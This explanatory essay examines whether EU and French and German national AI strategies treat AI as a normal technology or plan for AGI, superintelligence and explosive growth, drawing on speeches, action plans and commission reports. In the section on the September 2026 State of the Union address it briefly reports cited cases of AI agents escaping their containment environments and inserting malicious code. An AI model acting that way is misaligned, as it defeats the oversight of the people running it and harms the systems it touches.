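# Why European Official AI Strategies Treat AI as a Normal Technology

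## What "normal" and "transformative" mean, and who writes Europe's AI strategies

The European Union and most European governments have published AI strategies since the late 2010s. These strategies mostly treat AI as a means to higher productivity, stronger industry and better public services. Few of them plan for systems that could do most of the intellectual work people now do for pay, or for economic growth many times faster than any so far.

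In the autumn of 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission (the EU's executive), expressed both outlooks. On 16 September she told the European Parliament that it was time to slow down work on self-improving models, AI systems that can help build more capable versions of themselves. She was endorsing what the heads of the most advanced AI companies had told her, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*, and she promised to invite their laboratories to talks. On 30 November her special envoy for industrial AI, the Danish executive Jim Hagemann Snabe, handed her a blueprint. She responded that European innovation must reach "our hospitals, factories and farms in months", according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026).

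These statements are compatible, since a politician can believe that a few laboratories are building something dangerous and also want hospitals to have better software. But they rest on different expectations of what AI will become, and von der Leyen treated them differently even within the September speech. She gave a November date for initiatives in five industrial sectors but, as Help Net Security noted, no date for the meeting with the laboratories.

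### Five terms that measure different things

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, use the phrase "normal technology" to describe AI as a tool that people can control and whose effects, possibly large, arrive over decades as it spreads. Economists call that spread diffusion. It includes buying the tool and the slower work of reorganising firms, public offices and households to make good use of it.

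The word "normal" is slightly misleading because it sounds like "minor". Electricity was a normal technology in the sense used here. People stayed in control of it throughout, yet it changed nearly everything about how they worked and lived. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but the big rise in American factory productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants around electric motors.

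The ECB, the euro area's central bank, used the same comparison in a speech in November 2025. If AI spreads through Europe as electricity did in the 1920s, annual productivity growth could be about 1.3 percentage points higher. If it follows the American digital boom of the late 1990s, the gain would be closer to 0.8 points. Compounded over twenty years, the first would leave productivity nearly 30 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, and the second about 17 per cent. Neither scenario requires AI that thinks like a person. Both are based on analogies with earlier technologies and are not direct evidence of what AI can do. The speaker also allowed that AI might exceed both precedents, partly because AI systems can use their own output and so speed up innovation at the frontier.

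Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition depends only on effects, it would include a system that outperforms people in biology and nothing else, if its work there changed society that much.

"Normal" and "transformative" overlap. The industrial revolution took generations, and electricity was a large part of its second wave, so a normal technology could eventually turn out to be transformative. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The disagreement is mostly about speed and control. Those who urge governments to prepare for transformative AI usually mean a change of that size within years, or a couple of decades at most, and many of them doubt that people will reliably control the systems that cause it. A government can correct its mistakes as it goes if the change is slow, but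 if it is fast, the government may have to decide on schools, taxes and defence before it has the evidence.

The term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, describes a level of capability. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisations RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, uses it for AI systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. "Most" allows for some gaps, and "cognitive" excludes physical jobs such as folding laundry, which the study lists among the things that AI systems could not yet do reliably. A system could meet this definition in a laboratory before any firm had used it.

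Other writers use a different threshold for AGI, and some, as Negele and colleagues acknowledge, reject the concept outright. Two forecasts with different dates for AGI may therefore not disagree, because they may be predicting different things. Negele and colleagues find it plausible that AGI, as they define it, will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, and they present that range as one scenario with a lot of uncertainty.

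Superintelligence goes further than AGI and means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. An AI that could replace a competent accountant, programmer and translator would be well on the way to AGI, while a superintelligence would far surpass the best living mathematician and military planner. The two are often discussed together because the step from AGI to superintelligence might be short if AI systems can do the research that produces better AI systems. That is also why the September warning concerned frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and had little to do with the software a hospital buys.

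The last term, explosive growth, means growth in world output of about 30 per cent a year or more, roughly ten times recent rates. At 30 per cent a year, the world economy would double in under three years, rather than the little over 23 years it takes at 3 per cent. After a decade it would be nearly fourteen times larger, rather than about a third larger.

AGI would not necessarily lead to explosive growth, though people often assume it would. Suppose, for simplicity, that half of all working hours go to cognitive tasks and half to physical or in-person work, and that every product needs both in fixed proportion. If AGI does all the cognitive work at no cost, the people who used to do it can move to the other half, which then has twice as many workers. Output can at most double, because the physical and in-person work now sets the limit. Spread over twenty years, that doubling adds about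 3.5 per cent a year, which is high by European standards but far from explosive. Over five years, it adds about 15 per cent a year, but the growth stops once output has doubled.

The calculation is crude, and it assumes that the physical half stays as it is, which people who expect explosive growth would dispute. If AGI also designs cheap robots, or speeds up research so much that physical work keeps getting more productive, the ceiling rises, and growth then depends on how fast people can build the robots, power stations and factories. So AGI and explosive growth need separate evidence. An official could reasonably expect AGI within ten years and still forecast modest growth. That official would need a plan either way, because an AI that can do most office work raises questions about employment and security at any growth rate.

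### Who writes what

The Commission proposes EU laws and runs EU programmes. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, made up of national ministers, amend those proposals and pass them into law. The European Council, a separate body made up of the heads of state or government, sets the Union's general direction but passes no laws. Member states keep control of defence and of most taxation and spending. The EU budget is roughly 1 per cent of the Union's national income, while public authorities within the member states spend close to half of national income. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, reflects this division of powers. The Commission proposed it in 2021, Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024, and it excludes military, defence and national security uses.

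Many of the powers a government would want if AGI arrived, in defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, belong to national governments, and Negele and colleagues find no clear mechanism for using them jointly. If a Commission paper doesn't discuss how armies or intelligence services should respond to AGI, that may reflect a lack of interest, or it may be because the Commission has no authority over them. A reader would therefore need to check the national documents too before concluding that Europe has no plan.

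An official strategy is a document or speech in which an EU institution or a government sets out its aims for AI. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan*, from April 2025, is a clear example. It is a "communication", a paper in which the Commission tells the Parliament, the Council and two advisory committees what it intends to do. A communication creates no legal duties by itself, so the Commission's promises depend on later laws and budgets.

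The State of the Union speech also counts, though it is a looser commitment. According to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), the EU Treaties do not require the speech, which stems from a 2010 agreement between Parliament and the Commission. In it, the Commission President reviews the past year and outlines priorities for the next. The speech is good evidence of what the Commission's leadership thinks, but weaker evidence of what the Commission will fund.

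Advice written for the European Commission becomes official only if the Commission adopts it. The Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* describes Snabe as an unpaid special adviser with a mandate until 31 March 2027. ABC Color's *Von der Leyen recibe una hoja de ruta para impulsar la IA* (2026) reports that his blueprint gives his own views and does not commit the Commission, which will take stock of progress in March 2027. Von der Leyen's remarks on receiving the blueprint are official, but its contents are advice. The report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi, a former president of the ECB, wrote for the Commission in 2024 is also advice. Research that no government requested, such as the study by Negele and colleagues, is even further from official strategy.

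### Mention, assumption and provision

AGI can appear in a strategy in three ways, and arguments over whether Europe "takes AGI seriously" tend to go wrong because each side is looking for a different one.

A mention is the simplest case, in which a strategy names AGI. For example, a ministry's strategy might have one sentence in the foreword, "AGI may arrive within a decade", followed by sixty pages on digital training for small firms. If that sentence were deleted, nothing else in the document would have to change.

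An assumption underlies the forecasts. If a finance ministry projects income tax receipts for 2036 on the basis that AI will by then do most of today's office work, it has planned on AGI even if it never uses the term. Assumptions are the hardest of the three to find, because the reader has to infer them from the growth and employment figures. A forecast can also assume that AGI will not come, and usually nobody writes that down either.

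A provision is money, powers or plans that a government prepares in case AI becomes transformative. For example, a law could give a national agency €200 million and the right to requisition computing capacity once independent testers find that a model can do most remote jobs. That law would be a provision even if its drafters privately thought the chance of this happening was one in ten.

Few real measures are so clear-cut. The AI Act puts duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it defines as a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. These duties apply whether or not EU officials expect AGI, and they would apply to an AGI if a company put one on the European market. They are only a partial provision for AGI, because they let the EU demand information and safeguards from developers but do not address jobs or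 tax receipts.

The debate over what Europe should do has roughly three camps. The first would plan around adoption because it thinks Europe gains most by getting AI into its firms and public services quickly, whoever builds the leading models. Von der Leyen took this position in September when she said that Europe need not develop the frontier technology to draw the greatest value from it (quoted in Soares and Jahangir 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*). The second distrusts all talk of AGI, which it sees as a vague idea that helps AI companies raise money and distracts from the harms existing systems already do. The third wants governments to prepare for transformative AI without betting on it, by building readiness, meaning the ability to notice a large change in AI capability, secure access and bargaining power, and act in time.

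The first and third camps are compatible in principle, since a health ministry can buy diagnostic software while another office monitors the frontier laboratories. But they compete for money and ministers' attention, and they disagree about how much growth to expect and how soon.

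## What EU strategies say about AGI and growth

EU politicians were writing about superhuman AI before the Union had an AI strategy. In 2016 Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the European Parliament, drafted a resolution asking the Commission for civil-law rules on robots. Her draft said that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades. It warned that people who failed to prepare might lose control of their own creation, perhaps even endangering the survival of the species. When Parliament adopted the resolution in February 2017, it removed the warning and changed the preamble to say that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long term".

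Parliament kept only a mention of the idea that machines could outthink people. It asked for liability rules, compulsory insurance and an EU agency for robotics and AI, and it wanted the EU to consider giving the most autonomous robots their own legal status. These requests suit accidents such as a self-driving car hitting a cyclist or a care robot dropping a patient. Members could have voted for all of them even if they believed that machines would never outthink people.

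The Commission's first strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, followed in April 2018. The Commission compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, seven years before Narayanan and Kapoor called it a normal technology, and planned accordingly. It wanted at least €20 billion of public and private investment by the end of 2020, training for workers whose jobs would change, and ethical guidelines. In its White Paper of February 2020, it proposed that the law should be strictest where people use AI for something sensitive, such as recruitment, and the AI Act grew from this idea. A hiring tool would need strict rules because it affects who gets a job, however simple the software is. AGI fits badly into this scheme because the people who fear it fear the capability itself, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose. Lawmakers partly addressed this by adding rules on systemic risk to the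 AI Act.

In her State of the Union address of September 2023, von der Leyen quoted a statement, signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She proposed a worldwide panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one that assesses climate science, and offered European start-ups time on public supercomputers. The panel would have helped governments notice a large change in AI, so it counts as a small provision for one, but it would have had no power to respond.

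In his advisory 2024 report, Draghi instead urged Europe to build "vertical" AI applications, meaning those made for a particular industry, in sectors where European companies are already strong. The Commission adopted almost all of that recommendation.

Until April 2025, mentions of superhuman AI appeared only in texts with no budget attached, while the Commission's spending plans still compared AI to electricity.

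### Two sentences in the AI Continent Action Plan

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* mentions AGI twice in its 24 pages, excluding annexes. Both mentions are in the section on gigafactories, which are data centres with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors each. The largest machines in the Commission's existing AI Factories programme have up to 25,000.

In the first sentence, the Commission expects the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap in capabilities "towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", which it describes as AI that can handle highly complex and diverse tasks and match human capabilities. It bases this on the previous two years, in which models went from processing text to reasoning and acting as agents. This is a bold forecast for an official document, but the word "towards" weakens it, because almost any improvement in AI is a step towards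 AGI if AGI is possible at all.

In the second sentence, a page later, the Commission says that Europe has to help its AI companies grow in order to advance the frontier, again "including towards" AGI. It suggests that several EU-backed funds could invest in new models. It adds that public purchasing, which accounts for over 15 per cent of the Union's GDP, could give European suppliers an enormous market.

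In the plan, AGI is a reason to provide computing power and capital. The Commission wants to mobilise €20 billion for AI infrastructure, notably up to five gigafactories, and expects private investors to pay for much of it. The plan presents AGI as something Europe should be able to help build, but does not cover what Europe would do once somebody had built it.

AGI by almost any definition would affect workers first. In its chapter on workers, the Commission observes that AI is changing job profiles, and responds with degrees, fellowships, apprenticeships and courses in basic AI literacy. It cites a survey finding that 61 per cent of adult workers will need new skills because of AI, while only 15 per cent have had any training in using it. Training is a sensible response if most people keep their jobs and do them differently, but a much weaker one if AI can also do the jobs they retrain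 for.

The Commission does not discuss tax in its strategy. On security, it promises secure European cloud services for critical uses and lets the authorities allocate supercomputer time in an emergency, but it would want both with or without AGI. It does not forecast growth. Its closest thing to a macroeconomic estimate is that removing language barriers could raise trade within the EU by up to €360 billion.

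The programme would probably look the same without the two sentences. Von der Leyen had already announced the gigafactories that February in Paris. She argued there that very large models need very large computers, which would be true even if AGI never arrived, and compared the project to CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva.

The plan's section on gigafactories does contain an assumption about where AI is heading. One of the plan's success stories is a small Spanish textile company that used AI to detect faults in its knitting machines, which doesn't require a gigafactory's 100,000 processors. A gigafactory makes sense only if frontier models will keep improving as developers give them more computing power, and if it matters who can train them. The Commission evidently believed both.

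The gigafactory section's assumption that the next models will come near human capabilities is hard to find anywhere else in the document. The Commission wants to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to meet the needs of businesses and public administrations by 2035. It prefers to gain experience with the AI Act and evaluate its effects "before any possible new legislation on AI can be considered". This approach suits a technology that changes slowly enough for a review every few years. An official who believed the gigafactory section would want a faster way to change the rules.

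### Human reasoning "already next year"

Von der Leyen's own forecasts became firmer during those months. At the Paris summit, she mentioned that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). A few paragraphs later, she turned to the adoption of AI in the main sectors of the economy and said that "this should be Europe's focus".

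By May 2025, von der Leyen was presenting the forecast as her own. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that now "we expect this to happen already next year". She cited no study or official forecast in that speech or the earlier one, and a group of scientists later asked her to withdraw the May claim.

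The claim is hard to test. A model with human-level reasoning would not necessarily be AGI, since it might reason like a good mathematician and still be unable to run a small office for a month. The word "approach" makes the claim even vaguer. Two people could agree on everything the models of 2026 can do, and one might still conclude that she was right and the other that she was badly wrong.

Von der Leyen used the forecast to argue for a more flexible budget. The EU sets its spending for seven years at a time, and she said that 90 per cent of the current budget was allocated from the start and less than 4 per cent was flexible. She cited AI, along with storms, floods and heatwaves, as a reason this no longer works. She was right that the EU would struggle to respond to a sudden leap in AI if it had already committed nearly all its money elsewhere. A flexible budget would therefore be a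 provision in the sense used here, though a general one that would be equally useful after a flood.

The rest of the speech fits poorly with any expectation of explosive growth. Von der Leyen worried about how to repay the loans that the EU took out for its pandemic recovery fund, and called for new sources of revenue. If output grew by 30 per cent a year and Europe shared in it, a fixed debt would fall within ten years to about 7 per cent of its original size relative to income, ignoring interest. At 3 per cent growth, it would fall only to about three quarters. Someone who expected 30 per cent growth might still want new revenue for the next few years, but would probably not call the budget equation "daunting", as she did, without mentioning that growth might solve it.

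### The Frontier AI Initiative

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, is the clearest statement of the adoption programme. It covers eleven areas, including healthcare, robotics, farming, the media and public administration. The Commission asks firms and public bodies to follow an "AI first" policy, which means considering AI whenever they face a problem, while weighing its benefits and risks. Only 13.5 per cent of EU businesses were using AI at the time. The Commission is using around €1 billion from existing programmes to raise that share and carry out the strategy's other measures, and it expects this to attract more money from other sources.

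AGI appears once in the main text, where the European Commission writes that advances in memory, reasoning and autonomous behaviour are "paving the way" towards it. The Commission defines AGI as AI that can perform any cognitive task that humans can. This is stricter than the definition in Negele and colleagues' study, which requires most economically useful cognitive work. A system that could replace nineteen out of twenty office workers would meet Negele and colleagues' definition but not the Commission's. The Commission's definition is also stricter than the wording in the Action Plan six months earlier. The ease of this change suggests that no forecast or budget depended on the definition.

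The sentence is in a section on AI as a "production factor", an input that businesses combine with traditional ones such as labour and capital. The Commission goes on to discuss European sovereignty and competitiveness, and launches the Frontier AI Initiative. It does not discuss the effect on wages there, even though an input that can do any cognitive task would compete with labour across much of the economy.

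The initiative is meant to bring leading companies and research groups together to develop more capable European models. The Commission will invite them to express interest and then run EU-wide competitions to build open frontier models, which others can use and adapt. Winning projects will get free time on the EU's public supercomputers, and public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe will get access to the resulting models. A related research programme, RAISE, is to contribute a selection of leading European AI laboratories. The strategy gives the initiative no budget line of its own.

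This competition is the closest the Commission comes to a provision for AGI in its AI strategies. It would be useful if foreign companies one day restricted access to their best systems, because Europe would at least have people who know how to train a large model, and perhaps a usable model too. But the Commission designed it on the assumption that more capable AI is better and everyone should have it. The Commission has no plan for a winning model that turns out to be dangerous to release. A body that thought the contest might produce a system able to do any cognitive task would presumably have one. The Commission does want the models to be safe and secure, but it leaves open what would happen if those aims conflicted with openness.

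Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, spent one sentence on the initiative when she presented the strategy. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*, she promised companies "huge jumps in productivity", lower costs and major innovation, and citizens better public services. She did not mention AGI or quantify the productivity gains.

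The strategy goes further than the Action Plan on jobs. The European Commission says it will monitor AI's effect on the labour market, including any disruptions, partly through a new AI Observatory. Workers in sectors at risk of displacement, whether by AI or other causes, are to get access to extra training. Monitoring is part of preparing for disruption, but the Commission does not specify what would trigger a response, such as a given fall in office employment, or what the response would be.

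The strategy's strongest claim about advanced AI is in the chapter on defence, which doesn't use the term AGI. The Commission refers to an expectation that frontier models could deliver "strategic and military superiority". It proposes highly secure computing facilities for training defence and space models, and faster development of AI for battlefield awareness and command. This passage has more money and planning behind it than the sentence that names AGI. It provides for powerful AI in military hands, but the uses the Commission describes, such as drones and pattern recognition, are those of a weapons technology that people control.

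### Slower at the frontier, faster in the factory

Von der Leyen's September 2026 State of the Union address is the most serious challenge to the idea that the EU sees AI as a normal technology. As in 2023, she cited warnings from people who build AI, but this time she also predicted dangers herself. She told Parliament that "Models being developed will allow hacking on a level we never thought possible" (Reuters, *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks*, 2026), and she expected adversaries to have such models soon. According to Help Net Security, she also cited AI agents that had escaped their containment environments or inserted malicious code, and treated these cases as an early sign of worse to come.

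That is a public assumption by the head of the Commission about AI capability in the near future. The measures that followed were more modest. According to the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), its own summary of the speech, it will bring the main frontier laboratories together and discuss how Europe can "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". On this wording, the companies decide how fast to go and the Commission helps. Reuters described her as backing calls for a pause, which is stronger than the words it quoted. The Commission also committed to working with partners such as Canada and the United Kingdom on evaluating and verifying models, early warning and AI security. This would be real preparation if it came with staff, money and access to the models, but the summary mentions none of them.

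She also said that Europe needs its own AI capabilities, particularly for national security, and more computing power. Help Net Security noted that she gave no figures for the computing power or for the support she promised start-ups.

Her economic argument rested on the printing press, which a German invented and printers across Western Europe then mastered. She concluded that Europe can come out ahead by using AI well even if others build the leading models. The history of printing supports her, since Venice became one of the great centres of printing within decades of Gutenberg's invention. But Venetian printers owned their presses, while a European hospital that relies on a frontier model usually reaches it through servers controlled by the developer or a cloud company, which could cut off access. The comparison works better for open models, which a hospital can run on its own machines,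 so her argument depends on how good those models are.

In 2025, Von der Leyen had called European AI essential to the continent's future independence. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, read her September speech as a major shift away from that position. She seemed to shift back ten weeks later, at her press conference on the industrial blueprint, where she called access to the most advanced models "a question of geopolitical power" and warned that a Europe reliant on foreign AI would be "at the mercy of others" (Yeni Şafak, *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*). Both positions can be right if Europe should use whatever works today while building alternatives for the future, but together they make it hard to tell how much she would pay for those alternatives.

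In *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen set out how she meant to "kickstart" the European economy before turning to AI. She wanted a more complete single market by the end of 2027, faster permits, cheaper home-grown energy, a fairer trade relationship with China and banks more willing to lend. She also told governments that they faced clear fiscal choices. AI doesn't feature in that passage, either as a source of rapid growth or as a threat to the taxes that pay for public services.

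### Snabe's blueprint

Snabe's advice, delivered on 30 November 2026, is the adoption programme at its most ambitious. It is titled *Europe's Industrial AI Opportunity: A human-centric blueprint*, according to Key4biz's *AI industriale, presentato il piano di Snabe per l’Europa*. Six of its ten initiatives concern sectors: health, transport, farming and food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. The other four concern what AI in those sectors depends on: models, governance, energy and computing, and semiconductors. StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri de valorificare a inteligenței*, which relays the Commission's press release, reports that each initiative has a goal for 2030 and concrete steps for the next twelve months. The Commission is examining the recommendations and has not adopted them.

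The goals are bold by the standards of industrial policy. ABC Color lists an AI "co-farmer" able to run across a whole farm, "AI-native" armed forces in every member state, and 7 per cent of Europeans using driverless vehicles by 2030, which would be about 31 million people in the EU. Yet 7 per cent is also typical of the early part of an ordinary adoption curve, in which case most of the change would come later.

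The computing target is much harder to reach than it looks. Snabe wants Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity to rise from under 5 per cent to 15 per cent by 2030. Because the target is a share, Europe's capacity would have to grow at least twelvefold if the world's grew fourfold by then. The Action Plan aims to triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years. This includes ordinary computing, so the comparison is inexact, but growth at that pace would be far too slow. Von der Leyen's remarks that day gave some reason for doubt. The EU has 19 AI factories running, ABC Color reports, but she insisted that there could be no more delays to the gigafactories. The Commission had planned to open the official call for them by the end of 2025.

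None of the ten initiatives is about AGI. The closest is the one on models, in which Snabe wants to strengthen European frontier models so that they lead in research and cybersecurity. He also wants "world models", AI systems that simulate how physical surroundings behave. But he puts more emphasis on specialised industrial models. Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale* reports that he told the Financial Times that Europe should invest in these rather than compete at any price with costlier American and Chinese frontier models. He sees AI as an answer to slow growth, lost competitiveness and an ageing population, and a government might make the same case for any technology that raises productivity.

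Snabe's advice may well be right for Europe, but there is reason for caution because he chairs Siemens, an industrial group that would gain from this emphasis. Mediafax reports that the European Ombudsman has opened an inquiry into possible conflicts of interest after complaints from campaign groups. The Commission had assessed the question before it appointed him and found no conflict.

Snabe's report was due in March 2027 but was brought forward because AI was developing rapidly, according to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026). So the Commission and its envoy do see AI moving faster than they had planned for, and they responded by recommending that adoption happen sooner.

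### How far the premise holds

The table sorts the main texts by the three ways AGI can appear in a strategy. Claims about near-human, superhuman or self-improving AI count as mentions even if the text doesn't use the term AGI.

| Text | Mention | Assumption | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, robotics resolution, 2017 | AI could surpass human intellect in the long term | None visible | None tied to it |
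| Commission, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, 2018 | None | AI resembles steam and electricity | None |
| Commission, White Paper, 2020 | None | Risk depends on the use | None |
| Von der Leyen, State of the Union, 2023 | Extinction risk | Risk worth global attention | Proposal for an expert panel |
| Draghi report, 2024 (advice) | Not part of its argument | Gains come from use in industry | None |
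| European Commission, *AI Continent Action Plan*, April 2025 | AGI, twice | Frontier models keep improving with more computing | Computing and capital to build models |
| von der Leyen, budget speech, May 2025 | Human reasoning "next year" | Stated, without a source | A more flexible budget, for any shock |
| European Commission, *Apply AI Strategy*, October 2025 | AGI, once | Frontier models may bring military superiority | Frontier AI Initiative, secure defence computing, job monitoring |
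| von der Leyen, State of the Union, September 2026 | Self-improving models | Dangerous hacking ability is close | Talks with laboratories, joint testing and early warning |
| Snabe, industrial AI blueprint, November 2026 (advice) | None in the ten initiatives | AI spreads through industry by 2030 | More computing, stronger European frontier models |

The Commission's strategies largely ignored AGI until 2024. Since April 2025, however, the Commission or its President has referred to AGI, near-human reasoning or self-improving AI in both of its main strategies and in several major speeches, so the claim that the EU ignores AGI is now false.

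The claim that the EU doesn't plan for AGI is much better supported. Most of the funding attached to mentions of AGI goes towards building models or the computers to train them. Very little would help Europe cope with AGI built elsewhere, which is the more likely case given the Commission's own account of who leads the field. Job monitoring and early-warning work are exceptions, but so far they are only ways to detect a change, and there is no agreed response to one. The limits of the EU's powers partly explain why the strategies don't cover taxes and armies. The Commission could still publish an estimate of how AGI might affect employment or national tax receipts, but the strategies contain none.

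On growth, EU strategies treat AI as a normal technology almost without exception. EU leaders promise productivity, competitiveness and a new wave of prosperity, but neither the Action Plan nor Apply AI forecasts how much faster the economy will grow because of AI, and neither discusses explosive growth. The September 2026 address came closest to treating AI as something other than a normal technology, but only on security grounds.

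## What national strategies say

Any European plan for AGI would most likely be in national governments' documents, because those governments control most taxation, spending and defence. France and Germany matter most because they produce about two fifths of the EU's output. A French commission also publicly debated whether AI would end work or sharply raise growth, which no EU strategy has done.

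### The French AI Commission's forecast

In September 2023 the French government asked a group of economists, researchers and executives, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, for advice on AI. The commission consulted 7,000 people, held hearings with 600 experts and interested parties, and reported in March 2024. It took a middle position in the summary of its report, *AI* (2024): "We don't expect mass unemployment or an automatic acceleration of growth."

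The AI Commission thought that AI could double French growth, but not automatically. Using electricity and the American digital boom as precedents, it estimated gains in annual productivity growth of 1.3 and 0.8 percentage points. On these assumptions, French GDP in 2034 would be €250 billion to €420 billion higher than without AI, an increase about as large as the value added by French industry. The ECB speech of November 2025 later gave the same productivity figures, but it used the same two precedents, so it does not independently confirm the Commission's estimates.

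France's AI Commission put medium-term growth at 1.35 per cent a year without AI. Because that rate is so low, adding 1.3 points nearly doubles it, to 2.65 per cent. The economy would then take about 26 years to double in size, compared with under three years with explosive growth.

The AI Commission also explained why even this gain might not come. It expected firms to need time to reorganise, as they had with electricity, though less time for generative AI because it is easier to install. But France had already missed much of one technological wave, with wealth per head growing by 14 per cent between 2001 and 2022, compared with 29 per cent in the United States. A few American companies also dominate the data and computing power that new AI firms need. And the gain would be temporary, since productivity growth would slow again once every firm had adopted AI.

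The commission allowed for one permanent effect, which is that the growth rate could stay higher if AI also helps people produce new ideas. It said this effect was impossible to quantify and left it out of the estimate in euros. It cautioned, fairly, that a list of 2.2 million possible new materials still needs testing in the laboratory. But forecasts of explosive growth start from this effect, so an estimate that omits it cannot refute them. The estimate also could not exceed the gains from electricity, because the commission had chosen electricity as the upper precedent.

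The commission gave more data for its argument on jobs. It compared 321 French firms that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 with 897 that did not. Employment had followed similar trends in both groups before adoption, but then grew faster among the adopters. Firms that used AI for administration or marketing lost mid-level office and sales jobs relative to the others. The commission acknowledged that an adopter might grow by taking customers from rivals, who then employ fewer people. It also examined the tasks that make up each job and concluded that AI could directly replace only about 5 per cent of French jobs, because the other 95 per cent include tasks that AI cannot do.

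Neither result is strong evidence about AGI. The firms adopted AI before ChatGPT existed, and the 5 per cent figure depends on what AI could do when the commission wrote. An AGI would by definition be able to do many of the tasks that protected the other jobs. The commission did cite evidence on newer systems, including a study in which American freelancers lost work and income after ChatGPT's release. It accepted that such studies couldn't yet show the effect over several years.

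The commission had some reason to distrust alarming forecasts. A 2013 study had concluded that automation threatened 47 per cent of American jobs within ten to twenty years. The commission declared this wrong, objecting that the study assumed self-driving cars would arrive quickly and counted jobs exposed to automation as jobs that machines would take. These are good objections, although only half of the twenty years had passed when the commission wrote.

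The French Artificial Intelligence Commission was sceptical that AI would cause unemployment, but it took AGI seriously and said France should prepare for an AI "smarter than us". It expected machines to overtake people in more and more areas, gradually and over an uncertain period. It thought AI would probably help people with every task at work and at home by the end of the decade, while robots would take longer to spread because the physical world is harder to master. It gave little argument that progress would be gradual, though most of its other advice, such as retraining workers, depends on that.

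The commission responded to concerns about extinction by saying that AI able to surpass people at everything was hypothetical and might never come. It called for vigilance but did not want such prospects to dominate policy. It made partial provisions for advanced AI, recommending that France build the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems and proposing a World AI Organization with binding standards. It offered no plan for incomes or tax revenue in case its forecast on jobs proved wrong.

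### French targets for adoption

The French government had chosen to focus on diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, before the commission met. According to the Cour des comptes (2025), France's audit court, the first phase of the national strategy, from 2018 to 2022, concentrated on research. The government announced a second phase at the end of 2021, with diffusion as its central aim, and carried out most of it from 2023. ChatGPT was released about a year after that announcement, so it did not prompt the focus on diffusion. President Emmanuel Macron announced a third phase in February 2025.

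France's July 2025 adoption programme, "Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI"), aims to spread AI to all companies, as the title of *Le plan pour diffuser l'IA dans toutes les entreprises* (Gouvernement français, 2025) states. In his foreword, the Prime Minister wrote that he wanted France to be among the leaders in AI and to put the technology at everyone's service. The targets for 2030 are for all large companies, 80 per cent of small and medium-sized ones and half of the very smallest to be using AI, according to *Dare AI* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. A network of 600 "AI ambassadors" is meant to encourage them.

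The government could reach these targets with the AI models that already exist. In 2025, 18 per cent of firms in France used at least one AI technology, 8 points more than a year earlier, according to *Le taux d’usage de l’intelligence artificielle multiplié par trois* by Insee, the national statistics office. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share was already 58 per cent. Another 8 points a year would bring the overall rate to 58 per cent by 2030, so adoption needs to speed up to meet the targets.

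French parliamentarians have looked at AI more broadly, but their emphasis is similar. In *L'entreprise « 5.0 »*, senators Michallet and Garnier describe generative AI as a digital Swiss army knife that can do everything, then treat AI as above all a matter of each company's competitiveness. Members of the parliamentary office for science and technology preferred understanding AI to fearing it, according to a record published by the Assemblée nationale. The government has since followed the AI Commission's advice on evaluation, at least in form, by creating an institute, INESIA, in early 2025.

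### Germany's "AI nation"

Germany's cabinet adopted its wider technology strategy, the *Hightech Agenda Deutschland*, on 30 July 2025, according to the Bundesregierung's *Gutachten zu Forschung, Innovation und technologischer Leistungsfähigkeit Deutschlands 2025* (2026). The strategy's foreword presents today's research as tomorrow's value creation. In May 2026 the research ministry followed with the agenda's AI roadmap, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), which mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence.

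The roadmap's main target is for 10 per cent of German output to be "AI-based" by 2030. Companies could reach this in a stagnant economy by using AI to make what they already make, so it is not a growth forecast. The result would also depend heavily on what counts as AI-based. A car designed with AI software could count in full, in part or not at all.

The ministry relies on outside estimates of AI's effect on growth, which it describes as very mixed. The consultancy IW Consult puts AI's potential contribution at €440 billion of value added in 2034, roughly a tenth of current German output, though the economy may not achieve this. Spread evenly over eight years, it would add a little over 1 per cent a year, close to the French commission's range.

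The roadmap is bolder about work, predicting that practically every job in Germany will have some connection to AI by 2030. It expects some tasks to disappear and new jobs to emerge, and suggests that AI may help make up for a shrinking workforce. The government plans to respond mainly with training, and aims to raise participation in further education by 11 percentage points to 65 per cent. Like the EU's training plans, this assumes that people will still have work to retrain for.

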